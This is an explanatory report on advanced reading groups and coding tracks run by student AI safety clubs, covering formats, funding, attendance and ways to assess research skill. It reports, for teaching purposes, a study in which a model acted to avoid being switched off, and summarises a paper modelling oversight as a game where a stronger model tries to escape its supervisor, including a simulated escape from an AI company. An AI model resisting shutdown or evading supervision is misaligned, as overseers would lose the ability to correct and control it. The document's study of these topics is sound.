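# Advanced technical reading groups and workshops run by student AI safety groups

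## The programmes and the standard they are judged by

Student AI safety groups are university clubs whose members study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and what research or policy might prevent it. The group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, one of the larger ones, has a ten-member board and more than 70 students in its courses each semester. In April 2026 Georgia Tech's news service described it as "entirely student-run, with a small group of faculty advisors". AISST, the group at Harvard, has about 95 members. Such clubs barely existed a few years ago. There were about 70 worldwide when organisers from 13 of them contributed to the guide *AI Safety University Organizing*. According to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, only 37 of the top 100 US universities had one in July 2026.

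A newcomer usually starts with an introductory fellowship, a course of readings and small-group discussion lasting several weeks. The word "fellowship" does not imply a stipend. MAIA, the group at MIT, runs an eight-week version. According to MAIA's *Get Involved* page, sections of about ten people meet weekly over dinner with two facilitators, and there is no work between meetings. The summer 2026 syllabus, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), starts with trends in AI capability, then covers how a system can end up with the wrong goals, and ends with governance and careers. It also introduces two technical fields, mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight.

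Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Durham AI Safety's *Our Programs* describes it to beginners as "figuring out what and how models think". Researchers record the numbers inside a network as it runs, alter some of them and see how the output changes. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check themselves. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do. In another line of work, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, with the weaker model standing in for people who supervise a system more capable than themselves.

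Someone who has finished a course like this can follow a conversation about these ideas, explain why people worry about deceptive systems, and find the relevant papers, but may never have written code on the subject or checked a published result. Harvard's technical version is closer to research, since participants often read research papers and should already know the basics of deep neural networks and reinforcement learning. But AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* describes only eight two-hour meetings, or 16 hours in all. Participants also take in less than the syllabus covers. Technical cohorts at Georgia Tech finished 2025–26 at about half their starting size, and the *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (2026) reports that many fellows had stopped coming or stopped reading.

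The same organisers say groups want a further step because their graduates generally fall short of the bar for competitive research programmes, few professors at the university work on AI safety, and there is no "obvious next thing" to do.

Two of the research programmes that students apply to next are SPAR and MATS. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs applicants with experienced researchers for three-month remote projects, typically for 5 to 20 hours a week. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 and does not require research experience, but admission is competitive. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs SPAR, reported 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people, or more than one in twelve applicants.

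MATS asks for a larger commitment. Its summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks, in Berkeley, London or remotely. According to *Applying to MATS*, fellows settle on a project with a mentor in the early weeks, check in regularly with a research manager and finish with a poster. MATS's *Summer 2026* page gives the size as 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS (2026) has since moved to three cohorts a year. Each fellow in the winter 2027 cohort receives a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing.

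Advanced student programmes sit between the introductory course and research programmes such as SPAR and MATS. Organisers quoted in *AI Safety University Organizing* often reserve reading groups, retreats and research projects for members, who commonly must have completed at least the introductory course. The organisers generally send people on to SPAR or MATS for research proper. It is an open question whether students can prepare each other for those programmes without a professor.

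### Three formats

Paper-reading groups usually meet for 90 minutes to two hours a week to read and discuss research papers. CAIAC, the group at Columbia University, ran one on summer Saturdays for people who already knew basic machine learning. Members and alumni with some research experience led it. One older group, whose page is titled *Advanced Reading Group*, set aside about 45 minutes of each session for silent reading, so that nobody had to read the paper beforehand. At Durham, anyone may suggest and briefly present a paper, and prior knowledge is preferred but not required. The Bristol group adds lab sessions to the reading, according to BAISC's *Technical Reading Group* page.

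In a coding track, participants work through machine-learning programming exercises over several weeks. CAIAC's *Advanced Technical Fellowship* lasts eight weeks, with a 90-minute meeting and about three hours of independent work each week, or roughly 36 hours in total. Participants build neural networks from scratch, then study interpretability and evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do). They must be fluent in Python but don't need experience with PyTorch, the usual library for this work. Upper-year undergraduates and graduate students lead the sessions. Many groups borrow their exercises from ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a staffed London bootcamp of four to five weeks. ARENA (2026) scheduled its ninth run for October and November 2026. MAIA offers its members the ARENA material with hired teaching assistants.

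Weekend workshops and short bootcamps fit the work into consecutive days. The Harvard and MIT groups hold a joint weekend retreat every semester, where past participants have built a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) and replicated papers. According to CAIAC's record of the April 2025 event, the speakers included professors from Northeastern University and the University of Texas at Austin and researchers from AI companies.

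Bootcamps run full-time outside term. In *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026), the Oxford group, OAISI, announced a two-week bootcamp for 28 June to 10 July 2026. An earlier syllabus, in OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, included building a small version of the language model GPT-2 and replicating one or two papers. Applicants needed basic linear algebra, Python and some familiarity with AI safety, such as from an introductory course. MAIA's bootcamp, CAMBRIA, has similar entry requirements and experienced teaching assistants, and it aims to prepare people to replicate machine-learning papers. Ten eight-hour working days would total 80 hours, more than double the Columbia coding track, so any comparison of the formats has to account for time as well as method.

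### Who pays for the groups

Until mid-2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, funded most university AI safety groups directly. On 22 July 2025, Covarrubias and Topaz announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025) that Kairos would take over this funding. Open Philanthropy said it prefers to move small grants elsewhere when it can, and that organisers do better with more active support than it had been giving. The Pathfinder Fellowship replaced both Open Philanthropy's grants to organisers and Kairos's earlier mentoring scheme. Kairos said it would keep funding at similar levels. If a group has no legal entity, a partner organisation holds its money and organisers spend it using a card with a spending limit.

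The grants can pay for computing, speakers and food, and graduate students can apply for a stipend for their time. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* also pairs each organiser with a more experienced one as a mentor. Kairos asks mentors to have about a year's experience of running a university group and to hold three weekly calls, followed by occasional ones. Mentors help with planning and careers, but a Pathfinder grant does not in itself provide anyone to supervise a group's research.

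In fall 2025 Kairos had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. Its 2026 figure covers only organisers, who numbered over 100 a semester, up from 15. That year it also raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, the new name for Open Philanthropy, so the groups' money still comes from the same funder, but now through Kairos. The groups will get only part of the $50 million, because Kairos is also expanding SPAR, its own workshops and several new projects. For the groups, it plans regional organisers, more support for student-run events and new clubs at top universities.

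### Research-level understanding

As a working definition, research-level understanding is the ability to explain a paper, reproduce a result, judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and propose a sound next experiment. An outsider could observe each of these abilities. High attendance isn't enough to show them, because a room can be full every week for a semester without anyone in it becoming able to do research.

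In one paper on the Oxford syllabus, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, studied how the small version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They altered activity inside the network, watched how the prediction changed, and traced the answer to 26 attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word to another.

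To show that they can explain a paper, a student presents it for ten minutes at a whiteboard, without notes, to someone who knows it. The student has to say what the researchers changed, why the change matters for their claim, and what they did not claim. To reproduce a result, the student writes code from the paper's description, rather than running the researchers' own notebook, and either gets the main effect to within a margin fixed in advance or finds out why it does not appear. Coding agents can now write much of a replication, so the examiner should also ask the student to defend the choices in it.

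Judgement is harder to observe. One way is to have the student review a paper before seeing what experienced reviewers wrote, and then compare the objections. In the Redwood case, a good reviewer would point out that when the researchers disabled the heads that copy the name across, other heads partly took over the job. A small drop in performance after removing a head is therefore weak evidence that the model was not using it. In a debate experiment, a good reviewer would ask how often the judge would have been right without the debate.

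Students show they can extend a paper by writing a one-page proposal for a next experiment. It includes a control, a prediction, and the result that would count against the idea. An experienced researcher rates the proposal without knowing who wrote it. A student might propose repeating the Redwood analysis on sentences with three names, and predict which attention heads should still matter if the original account is right.

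MATS already uses a test that resembles part of this standard. Applicants to its empirical track who pass the first stage sit one or two standardised assessments of what MATS calls "research taste and technical implementation skills", and the coding assessment takes three to five hours. Research taste is judgement about which questions are worth pursuing and which experiments would be informative, so it overlaps with judging and extending a paper, while implementation overlaps with reproducing one. Admission to MATS is still a loose measure of understanding, because mentors rank applicants against one another for limited places, and the same student might get in one year but not the next.

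Students can check some of these abilities by themselves and others hardly at all. They can compare a replication with the published figure, and faulty code often produces visible errors. Misjudging a paper gives no such signal, and if a whole reading group shares the mistake, discussion may only make everyone more confident. Reading groups mostly practise explanation and coding tracks mostly practise reproduction, so I expect judging and extending to suffer most where no expert is present, but this is a guess without evidence so far.

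### Faculty guidance and other expert help

Faculty guidance is teaching or supervision by a professor or other academic staff. Many programmes without it still rely on other experts, such as PhD students, researchers outside the university or paid teaching assistants. MAIA hires assistants, for example, and SPAR typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a former MATS participant. If students do well under such people, that is evidence that they can manage without professors, but not that they can manage without expert help.

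A group that lists a professor on its website may still get little teaching from faculty. Georgia Tech's group has faculty advisers, yet its organisers recalled in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that no professors had been actively interested in AI safety and that they had long lacked qualified mentors. They then tried using faculty as mentors and experienced student organisers as research managers. More than 30 students responded to the call, and six projects were under way that summer. PhD students also make up for some of the shortage. One at Georgia Tech, Glenn Matlin, has recruited many undergraduates from the group for his own projects.

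For comparison, faculty lead a reading group at the University of California, Berkeley. Fithian, Holliday and Richardson, in *AI Interpretability*, describe a weekly 90-minute meeting led by a statistician, a philosopher and a PhD student in statistics. A limited number of participants can earn course credit by attending regularly and doing a group project. The organisers built the group around the question of which claims about a model's inner workings are meaningful, useful and reliable, so the course centres on judgement, the ability students can least easily check for themselves.

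### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether students can do without such guidance. Organisers' reports describe what a group ran, who came and who stayed, but their writers are assessing their own work and often depend on funders who will read the result. Surveys mostly show how participants rate their own confidence and skill. Records of research projects and later careers are easier to verify, but they suffer from selection effects, because a group that admits the strongest applicants will have impressive alumni whatever it teaches them.

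Controlled studies of learning can separate the effect of guidance from that of talent, if their results carry over to other students and material. Mentors and former participants can describe what newcomers to research still lack, but mentors mainly meet students who reached a research project and know much less about those who gave up earlier.

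## Organisers' reports on paper-reading groups

Most public information about student paper-reading groups comes from their organisers' retrospectives, schedules and event pages. Typically, someone picks a paper, the members read it, one of them presents it, and the group discusses it. In the better-organised groups, someone also writes down the questions nobody could answer.

### Choosing the paper

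Some groups pick a paper week by week, as the Harvard AI Safety Team (the Harvard group's name at the time) did in 2022. An organiser described the process in the comments on a joint account of that autumn, which the team published with MIT AI Alignment. Somebody would post in the group chat that they would love to read a certain paper, often one that had come out in the past week. The organiser didn't think this was an especially good method and said the group had been lucky. They recommended something more structured for members who hadn't done the equivalent of an introductory course.

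Other groups follow a syllabus. In the Carnegie AI Safety Initiative's *AI Alignment Reading Group* (2025), a Carnegie Mellon student led an eight-week programme that went from the basics through scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability to technical governance. A syllabus also saves facilitators work during term. Lucy and Josh, who founded the AI safety club at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, report in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that facilitators of a policy reading group there spent two to four hours a week choosing texts and planning sessions.

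Some formats are compromises between the two. The template in *Advanced Reading Group* has members choose each week from a prepared list, and anyone can propose additions. A research lab's group, described in MIT CSAIL's *Reading Group*, votes on a theme and reads about it for a few weeks. According to UBC AI Safety's *F2025* (2025), UBC started a technical group in September 2025 and spent the first session on a survey of the field, and members then helped decide the format and direction.

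An older paper has usually attracted replies, follow-up experiments and sometimes public reviews, which students without an expert can compare with their own objections. For example, in one week of its 2026 schedule, the interpretability group at Berkeley paired a well-known 2022 paper on editing facts inside a language model with a later guide to interpreting that kind of experiment. Nottingham, in *9030 ML reading group retrospective*, also favoured older papers after running a seven-week machine-learning group in San Francisco, though mainly because the reading list attracted thoughtful people. A syllabus of older papers with an occasional free week is probably the safer choice for a group without an expert.

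### Reading in the room or beforehand

Harvard AI Safety Team members met for two hours on Monday evenings in 2022, with dinner and silent reading. The Harvard and MIT groups used the same approach in their introductory course that autumn, as *AGISF adaptation for in person groups* describes. Participants read a text silently, discussed it, and moved on to the next. Most texts took 20 minutes or less to read. Slower readers needed about one and a half times as long as faster ones, so the organisers printed extra readings for people who finished early. Facilitators had to plan the length of each discussion and sometimes cut one short.

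Groups read in the room mainly because many people don't read at home. Harvard had assigned take-home readings the previous spring, and two organisers thought people understood the material better when they read it in the room. They suggested that people had been rushing the take-home readings just before meetings, and that in the room they could ask a facilitator straight away when something basic confused them. Discussions also seemed livelier with the text fresh in everyone's mind.

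These were impressions from comparing two different sets of students. The organisers also credited good facilitators, a high admissions bar and smooth logistics, so it is unclear how much the reading format contributed. Still, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative had a similar problem with unread texts, and after its 2025–26 courses it was considering longer sessions with the reading moved back into them.

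Research papers fit this format less well than short introductory texts. Suppose a fast reader needs 50 minutes for a paper. At Harvard's ratio, a slow reader needs 75, which leaves 15 minutes of a 90-minute meeting for discussion. *Why are reading groups and journal clubs bad so often?*, by a biosecurity organiser, advises against reading a long, dense document straight through together. It suggests reading selected pages for five or ten minutes, discussing them, and then continuing.

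Yan's account in *How to Run a Weekly Paper Club (and Build a Learning Community)* supports reading at home. Yan reports spending about an hour on each paper beforehand and estimates that skipping this removes at least 80% of the value of the discussion. Yan and the Harvard organisers agree that people should read a text properly before discussing it, but differ on whether members will do so at home. Members of an advanced group may do the reading more reliably than newcomers, because they have already finished one course and chosen to continue.

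UBC AI Safety's technical group asked for less preparation. Before its second session, on AI systems that hide their real aims, it recommended a 30-minute summary of a longer report. For mechanistic interpretability, it told members that a primer covered everything they needed, and the group then sampled several research papers during the session. Light preparation makes it easy for newcomers to join, but sampling several papers in an evening leaves little time to check how well any one of them supports its conclusions.

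### Presenting, discussing and keeping notes

In many groups one person presents the paper. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Evals*, an online club for papers on AI evaluations, allows up to 20 minutes for the presentation and 40 for discussion, and an author of the paper attended one session. The presenter gets the most practice. Members of the biosecurity group spent between 4 and 20 hours preparing short talks, while most of the audience in journal clubs of this type only skims the paper, according to the same organiser. A group that meets six times in a term, with one presenter per meeting, gives at most six people that practice.

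Giving every member a role spreads the work. In the biosecurity organiser's version, one member summarises the text, another brings questions, another picks out passages, and another looks up a confusing concept, so each has to read at least part of the paper. A university course described in Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* has roles better suited to learning to judge research. A discussion lead summarises the paper, one reviewer argues for its strengths, and another criticises it. The presentations and critiques count for 40% of the grade, and students can see the marking scheme. A student group can copy these roles quickly, but it still needs someone who can tell good criticism from bad.

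Mixed experience within a group is less of a problem than it might seem. The Nottingham group set up one room for basic questions and another for people with prior knowledge. Almost nobody wanted the second room, and the experts joined the first and enjoyed explaining things. From the second week, everyone met together.

Few groups write about their notes. Nottingham admitted that little record of the San Francisco discussions would survive. At a conference, the biosecurity organiser once met two researchers whose report the group had read, and had a list of the group's unresolved questions ready on a phone. Keeping such a list is an easy way for a group without a regular expert to get some expert help. A useful note would give the question, the passage that raised it and the result that would settle it, so that a visiting researcher could answer in a few minutes.

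### How many people came

The Harvard and MIT groups began in 2022 as one group of about 15 students who met weekly to read alignment papers. Over three months that autumn, they grew into two large organisations. Their introductory course enrolled about 130 people in 13 weekly groups, and about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote their account. MIT also started a reading group, with around eight active participants, on the science of deep learning, the study of why neural networks learn what they do. The organisers had hoped the group would attract newcomers. It did this poorly, but it kept experienced members engaged and generated research ideas.

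The organisers listed neglecting those experienced members among their mistakes. The introductory course took up most of their time, and MIT ran no advanced meetings until late in the term. Their success is also weak evidence of how well students learn without help, because all but one of the facilitators of that autumn's reading groups had done research on the topic, and most were PhD students.

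UBC AI Safety's situation is closer to that of a typical club. Its founders had found few professors interested in AI safety, and the city had no large organisation in the field. The 2025 technical group met every two weeks and was open to anyone. Attendance averaged 9.5 over six sessions. Fifteen people came to the first session, 11 to the second, 5 to the third (on safety evaluations), 9 to the fourth (on mechanistic interpretability), 7 to the fifth (on scalable oversight) and 10 to the sixth (on controlling untrusted models).

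The group survived, although its first three sessions suggested it would collapse. The numbers come from the event site Luma, so they may include people who registered but didn't attend. In Nottingham's experience, about half of those who sign up for an event don't come. The totals also don't track whether the same people kept returning, which matters more for learning than turnout. UBC's earlier drop-in policy group averaged about five people, and Lucy and Josh recommend asking for more commitment.

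At Georgia Tech, a reading group on empirical research for graduate students averaged about eight people in 2025–26, with about five regulars. The group produced one research project or extension of a paper, which is a decent result for a weekly discussion of that size. It is the only one of these student groups with a reported research project. But graduate students usually already have research training and a supervisor, even if the supervisor works on something else, so an undergraduate group with the same reading list might do much worse.

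### Groups with academic staff

Berkeley's interpretability group is led by faculty, but its format looks much like a student group's. Members read one or two papers a week, one member presents for 45 minutes, and the group spends the rest of the meeting on discussion. The organisers don't require earlier interpretability research, but they expect members to be comfortable with technical papers.

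The professors' influence is clearest in the syllabus. Fithian and colleagues divided the 15 weeks into three parts, covering what interpretability claims mean, which methods support them, and where they fail. By the end, members should be able to recognise when evidence is strong, weak or misleading. If researchers alter something inside a model and its behaviour changes, they may have found the mechanism behind that behaviour or only a convenient way to control it. The middle part returns to this problem repeatedly, and two of the weeks cover formal methods for telling these possibilities apart. According to the full syllabus by Fithian and colleagues, every discussion addresses what the paper claims, how to evaluate those claims, and what follows for AI safety.

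Because course credit depends on a group project, some members go on from discussion to research. Students elsewhere can copy the public reading list, but they would still need a statistician who can notice when an argument has gone wrong.

In 2022 a founder of the University of Southern California's student club told the Harvard and MIT organisers that nobody in the new club had as much research experience as their PhD students. The club later announced a reading group led by graduate students and a professor. Its stated aim was to find ideas that would lead to publications at top conferences. At Cambridge's student hub, CAISH, members instead discuss papers and research with invited experts, who have included a Cambridge professor and staff from Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, according to the hub's *Membership Application*.

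These reports describe plans and don't measure what members learned. Even if they did, comparing Berkeley with UBC would be unfair, because a graduate group at Berkeley starts with different students.

### An interpretability paper in 90 minutes

A reading group at a Danish university scheduled *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) for 2 March 2026 (AI Safety & Interpretability Lab, *AI Safety Readings*, 2026). The paper studies models that had received extra training on a narrow subject. Safety researchers often build such models on purpose, for example by training a model on false facts, and then test whether their tools can detect what happened.

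A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. Minder and colleagues ran the original model and the further-trained one on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, unrelated to the extra training. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the further-trained model's, then averaged the differences across the texts separately for each position.

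Here is the calculation for one position, with three texts and three numbers per activation. Real models have thousands of numbers.

| Text | Original model | After extra training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.2, −0.5) | (1.6, 0.1, −0.4) | (0.6, −0.1, 0.1) |
| B | (−0.3, 0.8, 0.4) | (0.2, 1.0, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.2, −0.1) |
| C | (0.4, −0.6, 0.9) | (1.1, −0.7, 0.9) | (0.7, −0.1, 0.0) |
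| Average | | | (0.6, 0.0, 0.0) |

The second and third numbers rise for some texts and fall for others, so these changes cancel in the average. The first number rises for every text, so its increase remains. The average therefore shows what the training changed regardless of the text's subject.

Minder and colleagues then asked what this average meant. They steered the trained model by adding a multiple of the average to its activations while it answered an unrelated request. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking produced a heading about the science of cake baking. They also used a method called Patchscope, inserting the average into a prompt that makes a model repeat words and looking at which words it predicted. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, the words included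 "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

They also gave the activation results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the training. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of 33 trained models. An agent without those results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

The researchers removed the average difference to test whether it mattered to the model. In the toy example, the difference lies entirely in the first number, so for text A they would restore the original 1.0 and keep the other numbers, giving (1.0, 0.1, −0.4). After the removal, the trained models got worse at predicting their own training texts. Two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the extra training had taught them to expect its subject everywhere. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the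 training, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose, although some models also absorbed the false facts less well. The researchers concluded that narrowly trained models may be too easy a test for interpretability tools.

A 90-minute discussion gives members good practice in explaining this. One member can work through the table on a whiteboard, and another can then explain what would happen if all three texts were about cakes. The average would mix the effect of the training with the models' different responses to text about cakes, which is why the researchers needed unrelated text. Mistakes are easy to spot because a member who has misunderstood the method will get the wrong numbers.

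The group can also practise judging the paper, starting with the 91% figure. It counts every description that scored at least 2 out of 5, and for the models trained on false facts, a 2 required only the general topic. The agent scored 4 or more for just 30% of models. Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts and only one had learned to love cats, so the 91% figure mostly reflects one type of training. A careful reader may also notice that the text on mixing in ordinary data gives averages over three sets of false facts, while the caption gives the number as five.

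Students may lack the knowledge to make some criticisms. For the removal test, Minder and colleagues needed to know how much damage removing any other direction would do. A random direction, the obvious comparison, could be misleading because the model may hardly use it. Removing it would then do little harm, and the real result would look too impressive. They used differences between activations from real text instead. A group could stop before that passage and try to design the comparison itself. If everybody proposes random directions, they can learn from the paper why those are a poor choice, but few papers explain their controls so fully.

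Reproducing the result requires code that loads both models, records their activations, averages the differences and feeds the average back in. One ordinary graphics card is enough for the smallest models in the study, which have about a billion parameters. Even if a coding agent writes the script, the members need to check it, for instance by comparing the original model with itself, which should give a difference of exactly zero.

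**Proposing the next experiment** takes perhaps 20 minutes and no code. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace appears because all the training texts share a subject. A student might propose training one model on two unrelated sets of false facts, and another on the same number of texts about only one of those sets. If they are right, each subject should leave a weaker trace in the first model. Equally strong traces would be evidence against their explanation. The group can check that the proposal has a control and a prediction. An experienced researcher would help most in judging whether the experiment is worth a week's work, which takes research taste.

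### A scalable oversight paper

Papers on scalable oversight sometimes contain more that a group can reproduce on the spot. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated supervision as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker model, and a Houdini that tries to escape its control. They borrowed the Elo rating system from chess. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, the Guard's chance of winning is

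1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard rated 1,000 has a 24% chance against a Houdini rated 1,200, and a 9% chance against one rated 1,400.

One question in the paper is whether it helps to go through a model of intermediate strength. The weak model supervises the intermediate one, which then supervises the strong one. Both steps must succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If a 400-point gap becomes two gaps of 200, the chance of success is 24% of 24%, or about 6%, which is lower than the 9% for supervising the strong model directly.

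The answer changes if the game favours the Guard. Suppose ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability, but a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini. The Guard then has a 50% chance of successfully supervising a model 400 points more able. With an intermediate model, the Guard leads by 200 points at each step and has a 76% chance of winning each, so the chance of winning both is about 58%. Students can work this out with a calculator and see that intermediate models help only in some games.

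Engels and colleagues had language models play four such games, fitted lines to the ratings, and calculated the chance of success across a 400-point gap in general ability. It was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company. The debate figure is much higher than the others but barely better than chance because, as the researchers point out, a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

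A second criticism is that the researchers tested only single steps of supervision and calculated the results for longer chains by assuming that the steps were independent. An error in the first step could easily make the second more likely to fail. Students could find both problems in a good discussion. However, they would have time in the session only for the final calculation, because reproducing the ratings would require running many games between many models (the researchers ran 50 escape simulations for each pair).

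### Whether members understood the papers

The reports are good evidence that students can keep a paper-reading group going for a term, usually with five to 15 people. They probably make this look easier than it is, since organisers whose groups fell apart after a few weeks have little reason to write about it.

There is much less evidence on whether members understood the papers. None of the accounts from Harvard, MIT, UBC or Georgia Tech includes a test of comprehension, and none of these reading groups is known to have given one. The closest evidence is the Harvard organisers' impression that people understood more when they read in the room, but that was in an introductory course.

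Some groups state what members should learn. *Week 6* of MAIA's current introductory course at MIT covers interpretability, and a stated goal is that fellows can give the strongest case for and against using interpretability to detect deceptive AI. An organiser could quickly turn that into a written question.

Testing an advanced group would take little longer. Before discussing the paper by Minder and colleagues, each member could calculate an average difference from new numbers, choose a comparison for the removal test and explain the 91% figure. At the end of term, they could answer similar questions on an unfamiliar paper, and someone outside the group could mark both sets of answers without knowing which came first. The result would be rough with eight members, but it would be more evidence than any of these groups has reported so far.

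## Organisers' reports on coding tracks that require machine learning

Students in a coding track, unlike those in a reading group, can find out within minutes that they have made a mistake. They meet for several hours, read a short explanation, and fill in the missing parts of a program until it passes the supplied tests. When they get stuck, they can ask a neighbour, the facilitator or a language model, or look at the published solution. UBC, Georgia Tech, a Finnish bootcamp and an Australian programme all took their exercises from ARENA, whose whole curriculum is free online.

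### The ARENA course

In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, Kaieda (2026) describes working through the material alone and lists five chapters with 33 exercise sets.

| Chapter | Subjects | Sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fundamentals | PyTorch, image recognition, optimisation, automatic differentiation, generative models | 6 |
| 1. Transformer interpretability | Building a transformer, then studying the insides of trained models | 12 |
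| 2. Reinforcement learning | Training by reward, including training on human feedback | 5 |
| 3. Evaluations | Designing tests, generating questions, agents, AI control | 5 |
| 4. Alignment science | Case studies of models that misbehave | 5 |

Chapter 0 covers ordinary machine learning. Participants build an image-recognition network and write their own version of backpropagation, the calculation that shows how to adjust each number in a network to reduce its errors. Work specific to AI safety starts in Chapter 1, where they build a copy of GPT-2 and then study mechanistic interpretability. In Chapter 2 they train systems with reinforcement learning, and in Chapter 3 they write and run evaluations of language models.

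ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, wrote Chapter 4 and announced it in early 2026 in *New ARENA material*. Participants replicate recent studies, such as one in which a model took steps to avoid being switched off before it had finished its tasks. They then vary the experiment to see whether the model was misbehaving or had misunderstood. Most of the chapter requires only that participants have built a transformer, so a group can start it without completing Chapters 2 and 3.

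The course has little on scalable oversight. A graduate of the 2025 bootcamp noted in *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* that it had no content on the topic, and none of the set titles Kaieda lists is about it. Students who want to practise it have to find or write their own exercises.

### Finding an induction head

The second set in Chapter 1 is about induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern. *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog with puzzles on the same subject, explains that if A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again.

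Before this, participants build the transformer, and much of that work is tracking the dimensions of blocks of numbers. The small GPT-2 represents each token as a list of 768 numbers, so two texts of eight tokens each become a 2 by 8 by 768 block. Kaieda could follow the mathematics but often got stuck on how these dimensions changed from one line of code to the next.

To find an induction head, participants first need a text that the model can't predict from its training alone. They repeat a sequence of random words, for example "lamp river seven cold lamp river seven cold". The model can't reliably predict the first four words, but after the second "lamp", a model that continues patterns should predict "river", and its accuracy should jump.

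Next they look at where each head attends. While the model processes a word, each head spreads a total weight of 1 over that word and the earlier ones. At the second "lamp", which is word 5, an induction head should put most of its weight on word 2, "river", because that word followed "lamp" the first time. If the repeated block has n words, the head should attend from word i to word i − n + 1. The average weight at those positions is the head's induction score. Here is the calculation for three heads, with made-up weights.

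| Word being read | Where an induction head looks | Head P | Head Q | Head R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, lamp | 2, river | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 6, river | 3, seven | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 7, seven | 4, cold | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 8, cold | 5, lamp | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Average | | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Head P is an induction head and Head Q is not. Head R spreads its weight evenly over all the words available to it, but still scores 0.16 because the sequence is so short. With a block of 50 random words, an evenly spread head would score only about 0.014, so a longer sequence gives a clearer result.

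Participants then work out how the model does this. It needs two heads in successive layers. The first copies information about each word to the position after it, so the position of "river" also records that "lamp" came before. At the second "lamp", the second head finds the position that records "lamp" as the previous word and predicts the word there, "river". Participants trace this connection through the network's weights and calculate how strongly one head's output feeds into another. They can also switch heads off and see whether the prediction gets worse.

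### What the tests check

Tests for this type of code can be weak or strong. *Building GPT-2 from Scratch*, an independent tutorial on the same model, has a simple test that feeds random numbers into a layer and prints the dimensions of the output. This catches many of the mistakes that held Kaieda up. It doesn't catch a student forgetting to stop each word from seeing the words after it, because the output still has the right dimensions. A stronger test in the tutorial gives the student's layer the same weights and input as the matching layer from the real GPT-2 and checks that the outputs are the same. A layer that can see later words would fail this test.

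In the induction exercise, the most likely mistake is an off-by-one error. A student who looks from word i to word i − n will measure attention to the earlier copy of the same word, and will pick out heads that detect duplicates. A test with a known answer exposes this immediately. With a model that nobody has studied, there would be no known answer, and the student would have to notice the mistake without one.

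A student can also pass without knowing why the words had to be random, or whether a head that scores well on random words does the same job in ordinary prose. Kaieda reports that the hints did not always explain why an implementation was correct, and worked it out by asking a coding assistant and running extra experiments. Other students may pass by copying the solution or letting the assistant write it.

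The exercises also leave few decisions to the student. *How ARENA course material gets made*, by one of the main writers of the exercises, describes the process. The writer replicates a published result, cuts the code into functions that each test a single idea, and turns the places where the replication went wrong into hints. When the writer replicated the Redwood study of "Mary" and "John", the central technique had many variants, some of them complicated, and the writer made the simplest one the first exercise. This is good teaching, but the writer has already done the part of the work that required judgement. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former ARENA teaching assistant, criticises the exercises for this reason.

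Some of the newer exercises are more demanding. In one from Chapter 4, participants have to explain what went wrong inside the model when a steering experiment failed. A group with no expert could set aside extra time for such exercises and ask each member to write an explanation before anyone looks at the solution.

### UBC and Georgia Tech

UBC AI Safety ran its coding track in early 2025. Lucy and Josh report that 26 people applied and the group accepted 15, who met on seven Thursdays from 5 to 9 pm, with dinner. The facilitator, Justice, was a computer science PhD student. Other groups had warned the organisers that attendance would fall sharply. Lucy and Josh report little dropout, but give no weekly figures for this track.

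After 28 hours of meetings, participants had got only halfway through Chapter 0 and had not yet reached transformers or interpretability. A couple of them kept meeting weekly over the summer, and Justice expected them to be halfway through Chapter 1 by September.

Justice attributed the good attendance mostly to luck. Food was probably the most important of the other factors, and people could come late or leave early. Participants also worked mainly alone and paired up only when they were stuck on the same problem. This meant they reached different points in the material, but Justice thought that solving nearly everything themselves may have made them more invested in it. Justice booked one room for questions and another for quiet work. Justice would have moved the sessions to eight hours on a Saturday or Sunday, because students arrived on Thursday evenings already tired from lectures.

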